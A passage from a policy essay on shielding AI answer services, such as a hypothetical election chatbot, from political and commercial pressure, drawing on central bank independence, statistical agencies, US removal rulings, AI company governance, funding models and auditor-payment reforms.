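| Making policy | 0.15 | The bank sets policy alone, has the last word in conflicts over its objectives and takes part in the budget process | The operator, not the government, has the last word on a disputed answer |
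| Objectives | 0.15 | Price stability is the main or only goal, and the bank prevails when it conflicts with others | A narrow, published mandate |
| Lending to the government | 0.50 | A ban on lending to the government, whether through direct advances or by buying its securities | A ban on specific favors, such as blocking a subject because an official asked |

A few clauses can greatly change BallotDesk's average score on the first group. Suppose the commission's head serves four years (0.25), the minister alone appoints the head (0) and can dismiss them unconditionally (0), and the head may hold no other office (1). The average is 0.31. If the head instead serves seven years (0.75), is appointed by the legislature (0.50) and can be dismissed only for reasons unrelated to policy (0.83), the average rises to 0.77.

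Because practice can differ from the law, Cukierman and colleagues also counted how often each country changed its central bank governor. They reasoned that governors who usually leave before the government does are easy to influence, and that turnover becomes a concern above a threshold between 0.2 and 0.25 changes a year, or an average tenure of four to five years. In Argentina the legal term was four years, but governors by tradition offered to resign whenever the government or the finance minister changed, and the country averaged 0.93 changes a year from 1950 to 1989. Low turnover is less informative, because an obedient governor can also stay for a long time.

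The legal scores hardly correlated with turnover. The median legal score in the 1980s was almost the same in industrial and developing countries, although governors changed much more often in developing countries.

### Turkey's central bank since 2016

In the 1980s, Turkey's central bank law scored 0.46 for legal independence, just below the United States at 0.48, but the turnover rate of the bank's governors from 1950 to 1989 was 0.40. Turkey strengthened the bank's legal independence after a financial crisis in 2001. The table follows the governors from April 2016, when Murat Çetinkaya replaced Erdem Başçı, according to Daily Sabah's *Turkey's central bank governor Çetinkaya removed from duty, deputy Uysal takes over* (2019).

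| Governor | Took office | Left office | Months, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murat Çetinkaya | April 2016 | July 2019 | 39 |
| Murat Uysal | July 2019 | November 2020 | 16 |
| Naci Ağbal | November 2020 | March 2021 | 4 |
| Şahap Kavcıoğlu | March 2021 | June 2023 | 27 |
| Hafize Gaye Erkan | June 2023 | February 2024 | 8 |
| Fatih Karahan | February 2024 | Still in office in February 2026 | 24 by then |

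The governor changed six times in the ten years from 2016 to 2025, a rate of 0.6 a year. Excluding Başçı, who left at the end of his term, the rate is 0.5, still at least twice the danger line. The five governors who have left since Başçı served 19 months on average.

President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan openly explained why he dismissed Çetinkaya. He said the government had told the governor several times to cut interest rates, and "He didn't do what was necessary" (Carnegie Endowment, 2019). On the next trading day, the lira fell 3 percent against the dollar. Ağbal lasted only four months (Yetkin Report, *Erdoğan dismisses Central Bank governor after news report*, 2021), and his successor was a former ruling-party lawmaker.

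Erkan's departure shows why an assessor should check official records as well as farewell messages. She said she was resigning to protect her family from a campaign against her reputation, according to T-VINE's *Turkish Central Bank chief Hafize Gaye Erkan resigns, replaced by her deputy*. But the presidential decree stated that she had been "removed from office," according to Yetkin Report's *Turkish Central Bank Governor Erkan "removed from office"* (2024).

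*When Erdoğan decides, law is null and void* (Düşünce Suçu?!na Karşı Girişim, 2019) contrasted the central bank's own law, which allowed a governor's dismissal only on narrow grounds, with the way Çetinkaya lost his job. Bianet identified the general decrees about senior officials that Erdoğan relied on instead. A year earlier, he had used another decree to transfer several powers over the bank to the presidency, according to Central Banking's *Erdoğan tightens grip on central bank with sweeping decree*. Verfassungsblog (2020) suggested that the government's lawyers might have neglected to amend the bank's law. Someone who read only that law would therefore have overestimated the governor's protection.

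In June 2024, Turkey's Constitutional Court annulled the decree that had allowed the president to appoint and dismiss governors of the central bank (CBRT), and gave parliament 12 months to pass a law. Erdoğan had by then fired five governors in five years, as Business Recorder noted. The justice minister replied that the constitution still gave the president the power to appoint senior officials, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Top court's ruling won't affect presidential powers, says minister*. According to CBRT's 2025 *Governing Bodies*, the president still appoints the governor for four years and sets the governor's salary.

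By February 2026, Karahan, Turkey's central bank governor, had served longer than three of his four immediate predecessors while keeping interest rates high. He may have lasted because he is independent or because Erdoğan currently wants high rates, and the turnover rate can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Whether independence works

The best-known evidence that central bank independence lowers inflation is a 1993 paper by Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers, which compared 16 industrial countries from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland had the most independent central banks and averaged about 3 percent inflation. Spain, New Zealand and Italy had some of the least independent banks and averaged between 7 and 9 percent. Growth and unemployment did not differ systematically with independence, so independence did not seem to harm either.

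Later researchers have extended the legal scores to many more countries. Garriga (2016) presents a dataset covering 182 countries and cites many studies that link independence to lower and steadier inflation. Romelli, in *The political economy of reforms in Central Bank design*, finds that governments have generally given central banks more legal independence over the past five decades.

Critics object that the causation may run the other way. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* points out that a public wanting stable prices may demand both low inflation and an independent bank. Germans who remembered the hyperinflation of 1923 might have punished any government that let prices rise, whatever the bank's legal status. Turnover has a similar problem, because high inflation can get a governor fired.

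The evidence for legal independence is also weak outside rich countries. Cukierman and colleagues found that central banks' legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where the turnover of central bank governors was a better predictor. Argentina, Peru and Nicaragua had above-median scores for legal independence and some of the world's highest inflation, while Japan and Belgium had low scores and low inflation.

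These results justify protecting the head of an AI truth source, but not much confidence that the law alone will be enough. The Congressional Research Service adds that, in one set of results, limits on financing the government seemed to account for most of the effect. If that is right, a specific ban may do more than a general declaration of independence. For BallotDesk, such a ban might forbid officials from asking the contractor to change an answer except through a public log.

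### How statisticians write independence into law

Statistical offices offer a closer model, since they report facts and don't set policy. The United Nations Statistical Commission adopted ten Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics in 1994, and the General Assembly endorsed them in 2014. The principles require statisticians to choose methods on professional grounds and to publish information about them. They also entitle an agency to comment when somebody misuses its figures. An AI operator needs the same right, so it can contradict a minister who misquotes its system. But no court or inspector enforces the principles, and they did not stop Argentina's government from interfering with INDEC, the national statistics office.

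The European Statistics Code of Practice, first issued in 2005, gives the head of a statistical office sole responsibility for methods and for the content and timing of releases. Governments must appoint that person for professional competence, and the law must state the grounds for dismissal, which may not compromise professional independence. European law backs the code, and outside experts review each country's compliance. Greek judges still convicted Andreas Georgiou for exercising the responsibility that the code gave him. A charter for an AI truth source should therefore also cover the legal costs of current and former heads and staff who face lawsuits or charges over good-faith professional decisions.

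Britain went further by separating the production of statistics from their regulation. The Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 created what is now called the UK Statistics Authority, a board that reports to Parliament rather than through a minister. Its Office for National Statistics produces figures, and a separate arm, the Office for Statistics Regulation, checks both those figures and government departments' statistics against a code. The Authority can withdraw its mark of quality, as it did in 2014 from statistics on police-recorded crime in England and Wales after finding that the police recorded offences unreliably.

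The Authority can also rebuke politicians in public, but a body like this depends on people caring about its reprimands. In 2017 its chair told Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, in a letter that he had clearly misused official statistics by claiming that leaving the European Union would give Britain back control of £350 million a week. Johnson disputed the criticism and faced no penalty.

A weakness of the British design is that the producer and the regulator belong to the same Authority, so a board that wants to protect the national office's reputation also oversees the people who criticize its work. BallotDesk would do better with two boards, one to run the service and one to judge its answers, with different people appointing each.

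### The American rulings of June 29, 2026

American law now limits how far Congress can copy such arrangements. For 90 years, Congress had relied on a 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*, to create agencies whose leaders a president could remove only for stated causes. In March 2025, President Trump fired the two Democratic members of one such agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without claiming that either had done anything wrong.

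In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold the firing and overrule whatever remained of the old precedent. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, who must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it on his behalf. The FTC exercises that power by making binding rules, suing companies and deciding cases against them. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) lists the energy, nuclear and product-safety regulators among the agencies now exposed to such firings.

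The same day, the Court ruled five to four that Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, could stay in office while she challenged her dismissal. Trump had tried to remove her in August 2025 over alleged mortgage fraud, which she denies. *Trump v. Cook* upheld the rule that a president may remove a Fed governor only for cause, and must first explain the evidence to the governor and allow a response. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the majority relied on the history of the first national banks, which Congress had shielded from political control of the currency. The Court did not decide whether Trump had sufficient cause, so he could try again to remove her.

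In Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook*, the former Fed governor Daniel Tarullo argues that the majority's historical reasoning is thin and that the justices in the majority mainly feared the consequences of political control over interest rates. But he thinks the five votes are solid. Good Authority's *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter* warns that a president has other ways to pressure the Fed, and that the ruling leaves open whether he can fire the heads of its regional banks.

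Placing an AI oversight office inside the Fed, the one agency whose leaders have this protection, would be very risky because of a footnote in *Cook*. Roberts wrote that the Court did "not suggest" Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy." Jones Day's *SCOTUS* presents this as a prohibition, although Roberts only declined to say that Congress could do it. Judging chatbots' answers about elections would be very far from monetary policy, and giving the Fed that job might also endanger its existing protection.

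### What an American body could still look like

The Court left some room outside what it called the "heartland of executive power." *Slaughter* distinguishes the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature," which may only help Congress legislate. It also notes that Congress has chartered private bodies, including the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University, without giving them executive power. The table compares the main options for a body that oversees AI truth sources.

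| Form | Can the president dismiss its head at will? | What it could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal regulator | Almost certainly | Make rules, fine operators and sue them | It answers to a president who may dispute the facts |
| Investigative or advisory body | Unsettled, but Congress has its best chance of preventing it here | Test systems, hold hearings and publish findings | Operators may ignore it |
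| Private nonprofit | No, if the government has no role in choosing its leaders | Test systems, and certify those whose operators agree | It depends on its funders and on access |
| State agency | No | Regulate within the state | Congress can override state law, and a governor may interfere |
| International body | No | Set standards and compare countries | Governments choose many of its experts, and it has no power to compel |

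The best federal choice seems to be an investigative body, which could resemble the Government Accountability Office. That office audits federal programs for Congress, and the president can't dismiss its head. Being in the legislative branch doesn't fully protect an office from the president, though. In May 2025, Trump tried to remove Shira Perlmutter, who runs the Copyright Office within the Library of Congress, a day after her office released a draft report on AI training. The Supreme Court has let her stay for now without ruling on the merits, according to the Congressional Research Service.

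If Congress wants a body that can punish, it can still make that body harder to control. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists quorums, supermajority votes and Senate approval of appointments among the options. On a board split three to two between the parties, a four-vote rule would require at least one member of the minority party to agree.

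These rules can also help a president who wants the body to do nothing. When Trump fired Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board lost its quorum and could no longer decide cases. Career staff at a body overseeing AI should therefore be able to keep testing and publishing without a quorum. The board should still need one to narrow the body's mandate or withdraw a published finding. If a president emptied the board, testing would then continue and the rules would stay unchanged.

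A state agency has more power than a nonprofit, and the federal ruling doesn't apply to it because each state's constitution governs that state's officials. But Congress could override the state's rules by law. An international body would be beyond any one president's control, but the IMF took more than four years to fault Argentina's data, and it had more influence over Argentina than any new AI body would have over the United States. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly agreed to create a scientific panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The panel assesses evidence and has no authority over any operator.

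No single form on this list offers both a protected head and strong powers. One solution is to divide the work. A protected investigative body or a nonprofit could establish what a system answers, and state regulators, courts and large customers could act on the findings. If a president captured one enforcer, the evidence would still be public and the other enforcers could still act on it.

### What boards and trusts can stop an owner doing

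Most AI truth sources belong to firms. Several AI companies have created bodies to limit the power of their owners or investors, mostly for safety rather than accuracy.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in November 2023 the nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive directly. It dismissed Sam Altman, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Under a restructuring completed in October 2025, the nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26 percent of the company but could appoint and remove all its directors. This is strong control on paper, but the 2023 dismissal shows that employees and investors can defeat a board acting within its legal rights. They could equally defend a truthful executive against an owner.

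Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and gain the right to elect a majority of its directors. This gives them influence over who runs the company, but not over particular answers. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it also disclosed that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. This allows the company to correct a bad design, but it also means the trust offers no protection against a majority of that size.

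Meta's Oversight Board comes closer to what a truth source needs because it can order Facebook or Instagram to restore or remove a particular post. A separate trust pays its members. But the board's advice on general policy isn't binding, so it could not stop Meta from ending its American fact-checking program, a change the company announced in January 2025. The board later criticized Meta for acting hastily.

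xAI had the weakest commitment and gave it up. It registered in Nevada in 2023 as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit, and had dropped that status by May 2024. Keeping the status might not have changed Grok's answers anyway. In Delaware, where many American companies register, only shareholders with a substantial stake can sue to enforce a benefit corporation's purpose. Users who receive false answers can't.

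None of these arrangements gives an outsider control over the system prompt, which an engineer can edit in minutes. A board that meets every few months may not learn about an edit until long after an election. The protection has to cover the person who approves changes to answers, as it covers editors at some newspapers. When Rupert Murdoch bought The Times of London in 1981, he promised the government that independent directors would have to approve the appointment or dismissal of an editor. Harold Evans, his first editor, resigned under pressure a year later, so the directors never had to vote on dismissing him.

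An AI firm could learn from both the promise and its failure. It could name one senior employee who must approve any change that affects answers within the mandate, and require outside trustees to consent before the firm dismisses that person, cuts their pay or moves them to another job. The trustees should also interview anyone who resigns from the post and publish a report, because an owner who can't dismiss someone can still make the job so unbearable that they quit. The trustees also need the right to see every change as it happens, so that they don't have to rely on the owner's account. An owner with full voting control could still abolish the post, but if the firm has promised to keep it in contracts with customers, abolishing it would give those customers a reason to sue or leave.

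### Who holds the independent body to account

The main objection to all such protection is that voters can't remove the people it protects. *Slaughter* makes this case well. Roberts argues that voters can reward or punish a president for what officials do only if the president controls those officials. He quotes an earlier ruling: "The diffusion of power carries with it a diffusion of accountability." He adds that independent agencies don't escape politics, because an agency shielded from the president tends to become more dependent on Congress. An AI oversight body might likewise learn to please the committee that reviews its work.

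In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor replies partly that Congress has created agencies with some independence since 1887, and that voters have always been able to elect a Congress that would abolish them. She also asks why only the agency that sets interest rates should keep its protection. The majority answers in *Cook* that political control of money is especially dangerous. That reasoning could also apply to election results and official statistics, but the Court relied on a historical precedent that AI oversight lacks.

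A better reply depends on how much the body can decide. In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued that legislators should delegate to an independent agency only if they can state its goal clearly enough for the public to monitor. A body that must ensure "balanced" information would fail this test, but one that checks whether BallotDesk reports certified election results correctly would pass, because elected politicians have chosen the subject and anyone can compare the answers with the record. Since an election can't change which count is correct, voters lose very little by giving up the power to dismiss someone for reporting it.

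Experts can still make the same mistakes, or share a political outlook that they mistake for neutrality. Staggered terms and several appointing bodies reduce that risk, and published dissents help outsiders notice when it happens. The head should also be removable for cause, including poor work. BallotDesk's charter could let the legislature dismiss the commission's head after a hearing if outside testers find a pattern of errors, but not because the minister dislikes one answer.

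## Paying for the system and its auditors without giving the payer control

A minister who can't dismiss the head of BallotDesk's commission can still cut the commission's budget. A cut requires no hearing or accusation, and the minister can nearly always give a respectable reason for it, such as a deficit. Money can also influence the service's auditors, because an auditor who needs the operator to renew its contract next year has a reason to be lenient.

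### Who can cut the money, and how fast

The table compares eight ways to pay for an AI truth source or its auditors. The speeds are typical. Many organizations combine several kinds of income.

| Way of paying | Who can cut the money | How quickly | What that can buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | The legislature, and often the ministry that passes the money on | Within a year, or overnight if a budget lapses | Caution about answers that might annoy either of them |
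| Own income, as at the Federal Reserve | The legislature, by changing the law | Usually years | Very little |
| Levy on an industry | Whoever sets the rate, and any large payer that leaves | A year or more | Leniency toward the largest payers |
| Licence fee with a multi-year charter, as at the BBC | The government, when it sets the fee or renews the charter | Every few years | Good behavior as renewal approaches |
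| Advertising | Advertisers | Days | Silence about their products |
| Subscriptions | Users, one at a time | A month | Answers that subscribers like to hear |
| Government contracts | The agency that buys the service | Days to months | Influence over answers, including those that other customers get |
| Philanthropy | A few donors | At the end of a grant | A say in which subjects get attention |

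The Federal Reserve lives mainly on interest from the securities it owns, so Congress doesn't vote on its budget. In 2022 it began paying banks more interest than it earned, but it recorded the loss and kept operating. An AI operator can't create money, so its nearest equivalent is an endowment. A service that costs $10 million a year would need an endowment of about $250 million if it spent 4 percent of it each year. Even this kind of income depends on the law that protects it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve to avoid annual votes, but in 2025 Congress cut the maximum it may draw by almost half.

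British households that watch live television pay for the BBC through a licence fee, under a charter that runs from 2017 to the end of 2027. The charter prevents a sudden closure, but ministers still set the fee, and in 2022 they froze it for two years while inflation passed 10 percent. A charter for an AI service should therefore fix the formula for the service's income as well as how long the charter lasts.

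A levy works badly when the body it funds depends too heavily on one payer. The US Office of Thrift Supervision relied on fees from the savings banks it supervised, and Washington Mutual alone paid 12 to 15 percent of them. Banks could also switch to another regulator. The office supervised Washington Mutual leniently until the bank failed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the office.

### What a shortage did to American statistics

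The United States pays for most of its official statistics by annual appropriation. *2026 Midyear Update* (Pierson, Bowen and colleagues, 2026) found that all 13 main statistical agencies had lost staff since January 2025. Between the fall of 2024 and mid-2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics went from 2,321 employees to 1,846, and the farm statistics agency from 800 to 484. The National Center for Education Statistics went from about 100 to 12.

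Much of the financial decline predates the Trump administration. Nine agencies with comparable records lost an average of 19 percent of their purchasing power between 2009 and 2026. The Economic Policy Institute's *Consequences of austerity* also attributes the decline to 15 years of underinvestment, which it argues the administration has accelerated.

Congress has resisted some of the cuts. The White House asked for 8 percent less for the Bureau of Labor Statistics in 2026, but Congress gave it 0.6 percent more, which is still a cut of about 2 percent after inflation. However, the executive branch can hold back money that Congress has already approved. The education statistics agency had $315 million for 2025, but as of spring 2026 the Education Department and the White House budget office had agreed to spend only $154 million of it. Pierson and colleagues believe this is unprecedented.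 Twenty-five of the agency's 74 studies and data tools are now inactive, including work on school crime and on teachers.

In April 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) stopped collecting prices for the consumer price index in Lincoln, Nebraska, and Provo, Utah, and in June it stopped in Buffalo, New York. BLS said it was matching its workload to its resources and had also suspended about 15 percent of the sample in the other 72 areas. When a price is missing, BLS estimates it from similar prices, preferably in the same area. Bloomberg Law's *BLS Leans More on Second-Best Option for Filling in CPI Blanks* (2025) reported that a less precise method accounted for 36 percent of these estimates in August 2025, up from 9 percent in February.

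According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, a lapse in its budget stopped it from collecting any prices from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and the gap was still affecting its rent indexes in April 2026.

Other damage will take longer to appear. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation’s Data at Risk* (2025) reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) dropped many producer price series and slowed the modernization of two large surveys. In Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses* (2026), former BLS commissioner Erica Groshen said that economists with doctorates were collecting data, a job for field staff.

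Nobody has shown that the government cut BLS to punish it for its figures. Most of the staff losses came from buyouts and dismissals across the whole government, and the farm statistics agency lost a much larger share of its staff, though it had no comparable quarrel with the president. The staff shortage made the price index less precise, which helps anyone who wants to dismiss it, but there is no sign that it pushed the index up or down. Heidi Shierholz, a former chief economist at the Labor Department, told Bloomberg Tax that whistleblowers would expose actual meddling, and that withheld resources and lost trust might do more lasting damage.

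Bloom, Groshen and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Value of Reliable Statistics* that trust in official statistics is worth about $25 for every dollar of the BLS's budget. They measured how much economic policy uncertainty rose after Trump fired the BLS commissioner and converted the rise into economic losses. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Trump had also ordered new tariffs the day before the firing, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The public's trust has changed less than the rise in uncertainty might suggest. According to the American Statistical Association's *Assessing and Monitoring the Health of Federal Statistics*, 51 percent of American adults tended to trust federal statistics in September 2026, compared with 55 percent in June 2025, a difference that could be due to chance.

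A funding shortage would be harder to notice in an AI truth source than in a statistical agency. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics announced that it had stopped collecting prices in Buffalo, but a chatbot will keep answering in the same confident tone when its operator can no longer afford up-to-date documents or human checks. The operator should therefore publish the age of its documents and the number of answers its staff check each month. If the legislature misses a budget deadline, last year's funding should continue automatically.

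### When the party being judged pays the judge

Generous pay doesn't make an auditor independent if the party being audited chooses and pays it. This arrangement is called issuer-pays, after credit ratings, where the issuer of a bond hires an agency to grade how likely it is to repay. Until about 1970, investors bought the ratings. The agencies then began to charge issuers, partly because photocopiers let investors share the ratings for free.

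Before 2008, banks bundled thousands of mortgages into securities and needed a triple-A rating to sell them to cautious investors. A bank could show a planned deal to several rating agencies and hire the one that offered the most favorable rating. An agency that lost the deal earned little for its work, and a handful of banks brought in much of the business. Moody's eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

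This was partly an honest mistake, since the agencies, like most banks, underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies that suggest the fees also played a part. In one, an agency's surveillance staff judged complex securities more accurately than its more business-oriented ratings team did, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. The other compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by issuers and one by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

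Reforms changed the rules for credit rating agencies, but issuers still choose and pay them. In 2008, New York's attorney general got the agencies to charge for their reviews upfront, so that they would earn something even if they lost the deal. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 limited the other services they could sell and removed ratings from many federal rules. The Senate had voted for a board that would assign agencies to rate complex securities, but the final law required only a study, and regulators never created the board. Companies also still choose the accountants who audit them, although Congress created a national audit regulator in 2002.

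### The experiment in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested the effect of changing how auditors are paid. The Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. An auditor visits in three seasons and measures pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimneys. The plants hired and paid the auditors, though auditors could lose their license for a false report and no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row. Plants typically paid about 24,000 rupees ($480), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

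The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants under the old system and randomly chose 233 for a new one, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
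- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59 percent of the engineers' readings were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell just under the limit, where a false report would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

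The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, from 29 percent of readings to roughly 5 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so differences in auditor quality can't explain the whole change.

Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. (Standard deviations put pollutants with different units on one scale.) The drop came mostly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. This is probably because the regulator was much more likely to punish extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in less than 10 percent of the mildest cases. Part of the average effect also came from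 a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. Because the experiment introduced all four parts together, it can't show how much each contributed, but reported pollution jumped when auditors began earning bonuses for accuracy, which suggests that the bonuses helped. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that auditors and engineers might eventually learn to collude.

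Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide in 2015. According to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research center behind the experiment, software now assigns the auditors, so neither regulators nor auditors can influence the choice. J-PAL puts the fall in emissions in the experiment at 28 percent, while the paper reports it in standard deviations.

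### What AI auditors could copy

The lottery and the central pool would be easy to copy. An AI operator would pay into the pool, and software would pick the auditor from a list of qualified ones. The list would be short, though, and a new team might need weeks to learn how a system works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. For AI, three years might be suitable. The fee should cover a set number of test questions and human raters. A price too low to cover that work is a reason to doubt the audit, as it was in Gujarat.

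Repeat checks should work even better for AI than for factories. A factory's smoke changes from day to day, but a second team can ask the same model the same questions if the operator has kept that version. Both teams would need to ask each question many times because answers vary by chance.

Paying auditors for accuracy is the hardest part to transfer. Gujarat's engineers and auditors used the same instruments, but two honest people can disagree about whether an AI system's answer is slanted. If pay depended on matching the second team's judgments, auditors would try to guess its opinions. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which whoever pays the auditor secretly changes something and checks whether the auditor reports it. The pool's managers could plant a slant in a private copy of the AI system and pay a bonus to auditors who find it.

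Gujarat's dirtiest plants cleaned up because accurate reports exposed them to penalties. An accurate report on a slanted chatbot may change nothing unless a regulator or a large customer acts on it. Nobody appears to have tried the Gujarat audit reforms on AI auditors yet.

### How AI systems and their evaluators earn money in 2026

Commercial AI truth sources are funded by subscriptions, business customers, advertising and investors. Schneier and Sanders noted in *Trust Issues in AI* (December 2024) that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, expected to make money from AI through usage fees, premium models and advertising. They argued for publicly funded models as a counterweight.

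OpenAI began showing advertisements to some American users of ChatGPT in February 2026. It promised to label them, to keep them away from sensitive subjects such as politics and health, and not to let them influence answers. Anthropic promised the same month to keep Claude free of advertising. OpenAI's promise rules out paid answers, but the company could still avoid offending its biggest advertisers. If OpenAI published a list of them, outsiders could compare ChatGPT's answers about those advertisers with its answers about their competitors.

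In 2025, Google agreed to sell US federal agencies access to its models for 47 cents per agency, and xAI did so for 42 cents. The companies probably accepted these prices to win future contracts, so even a customer that pays almost nothing can influence them.

Evaluators have different rules about taking money from the companies they test. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. NewsGuard tests chatbots and also sells its data to AI companies. Epoch AI, a research institute, built a mathematics test called FrontierMath with money from OpenAI, which also got access to most of the problems. Epoch's contract barred it from disclosing OpenAI's involvement until OpenAI announced a model that did well on the test.

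An evaluator that refuses fees is still not fully independent, because it benefits from free access that the company can withdraw. Donors can also withdraw their funding. It would be safer to require operators to give access to an evaluator chosen by lottery and to publish every payment and contract term.

### A levy in numbers

Suppose AI operators earn $2.5 billion a year in BallotDesk's country, of which the largest earns $1 billion, and auditing them properly costs $10 million a year. A 0.5 percent levy on that revenue raises $12.5 million a year, and the extra $2.5 million builds a $10 million reserve in four years.

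The largest operator pays 40 percent of the levy and could threaten to leave the country after a bad audit. The legislature could limit this threat by capping any one operator's share at 30 percent and charging the others slightly more.

| | No cap | Cap of 30 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Largest operator pays | $5 million | $3.75 million |
| Rate for the others | 0.50 percent | 0.58 percent |
| The others pay | $7.5 million | $8.75 million |
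| Yearly shortfall if the largest leaves | $2.5 million | $1.25 million |
| How long a full reserve lasts | 4 years | 8 years |

The cap is somewhat unfair, because smaller firms pay a higher rate than the largest. The reserve is also weakest at the start. If the largest operator left after one year, the $2.5 million saved by then would cover the uncapped shortfall for only one more year. The legislature should therefore lend the pool its full reserve on the first day. Without a reserve, the remaining operators would have to pay about 0.67 percent to balance the budget. The law should make that increase automatic, so nobody has to ask a minister for it.

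Revenue is an imperfect basis for charging firms, because a firm can book its sales abroad or offer its chatbot for free inside a social network. A minimum charge per million users would cover both cases.

BallotDesk has no revenue, so the legislature would have to pay for the service and for its share of the audit pool. The legislature could set both amounts for six years, raise them with inflation, and have the treasury send the money directly to the commission and the pool. The interior minister would then need a new law to cut either amount.

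## Controlling and publishing changes to the system

Even with secure funding, someone at BallotDesk's contractor could add a line to the system prompt the night before an election. To prevent that, the service needs rules about who may change the system, when, and what they must publish. Statistical agencies have had such rules for decades, because a minister who can't alter a figure may still gain by delaying it, seeing it early or explaining it to the public first.

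### How statistical agencies release figures

The main US rules for market-moving figures such as jobs and inflation come from the Office of Management and Budget's *Statistical Policy Directive on Compilation, Release, and Evaluation* (1985). Britain's rules are in a code that the Office for Statistics Regulation enforces. The table combines both sets.

| Rule | What it requires | Abuse it prevents |
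|---|---|---|
| Fixed calendar | US agencies announce next year's release dates in this year's last report. British ones give a firm date four weeks ahead where possible, and usually publish at 9:30 a.m. | A minister delays bad news until after an election |
| Notice of new methods | US agencies announce a change at least three reports before it affects a monthly or quarterly figure, then describe its impact | Officials choose a method after seeing which result it gives |
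| Revision policy | US agencies make routine revisions only on schedule and fully explain any others | Someone quietly replaces an embarrassing figure |
| Limits on pre-release access | The US president gets figures as soon as they are ready. Others who get them under embargo may have them at most 30 minutes early | Officials trade on the figure or prepare a flattering story |
| Separation from comment | British releases can't include ministers' statements. US officials outside the agency must wait before commenting | The public hears the minister's version first |

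The American rule that officials must wait before commenting on new economic data dates from the Nixon administration, which drew wide criticism in 1971 for how it described unemployment figures, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Statistical Policy Directive 4*. An April 2026 opinion piece in The American Prospect says Nixon's labor secretary twice described the job numbers more favorably than the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) did, and then canceled the bureau's press briefings. Axios' *The rule that silences the White House on economic data* (2022) reported that some recent officials found the rule outdated. The Office of Management and Budget's *Executive Office of the President February 15, 2024* (2024) changed only the length of the wait, from an hour to half an hour.

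These rules are hard to enforce against a president. At 8:20 p.m. on January 8, 2026, Trump posted a chart that included December's job figures, which BLS was due to publish the next morning. The totals in the chart matched those in the official report. "When people give me things, I post them," he told reporters, but a White House official told CBS News that the disclosure was inadvertent. A former BLS employee told The American Prospect that the bureau's acting commissioner had threatened to end the White House's early access, and that the two sides then agreed that the embargo label had appeared only on the first page. On February 20, Trump blamed Democrats for weak GDP figures about half an hour before their release. Both breaches were easy to prove because the release times were fixed.

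BLS released inflation and employment data at improper times in 2024, and an inspector general later found that it needed more safeguards (Revell, 2026, *BLS took steps to fix data release failures*).

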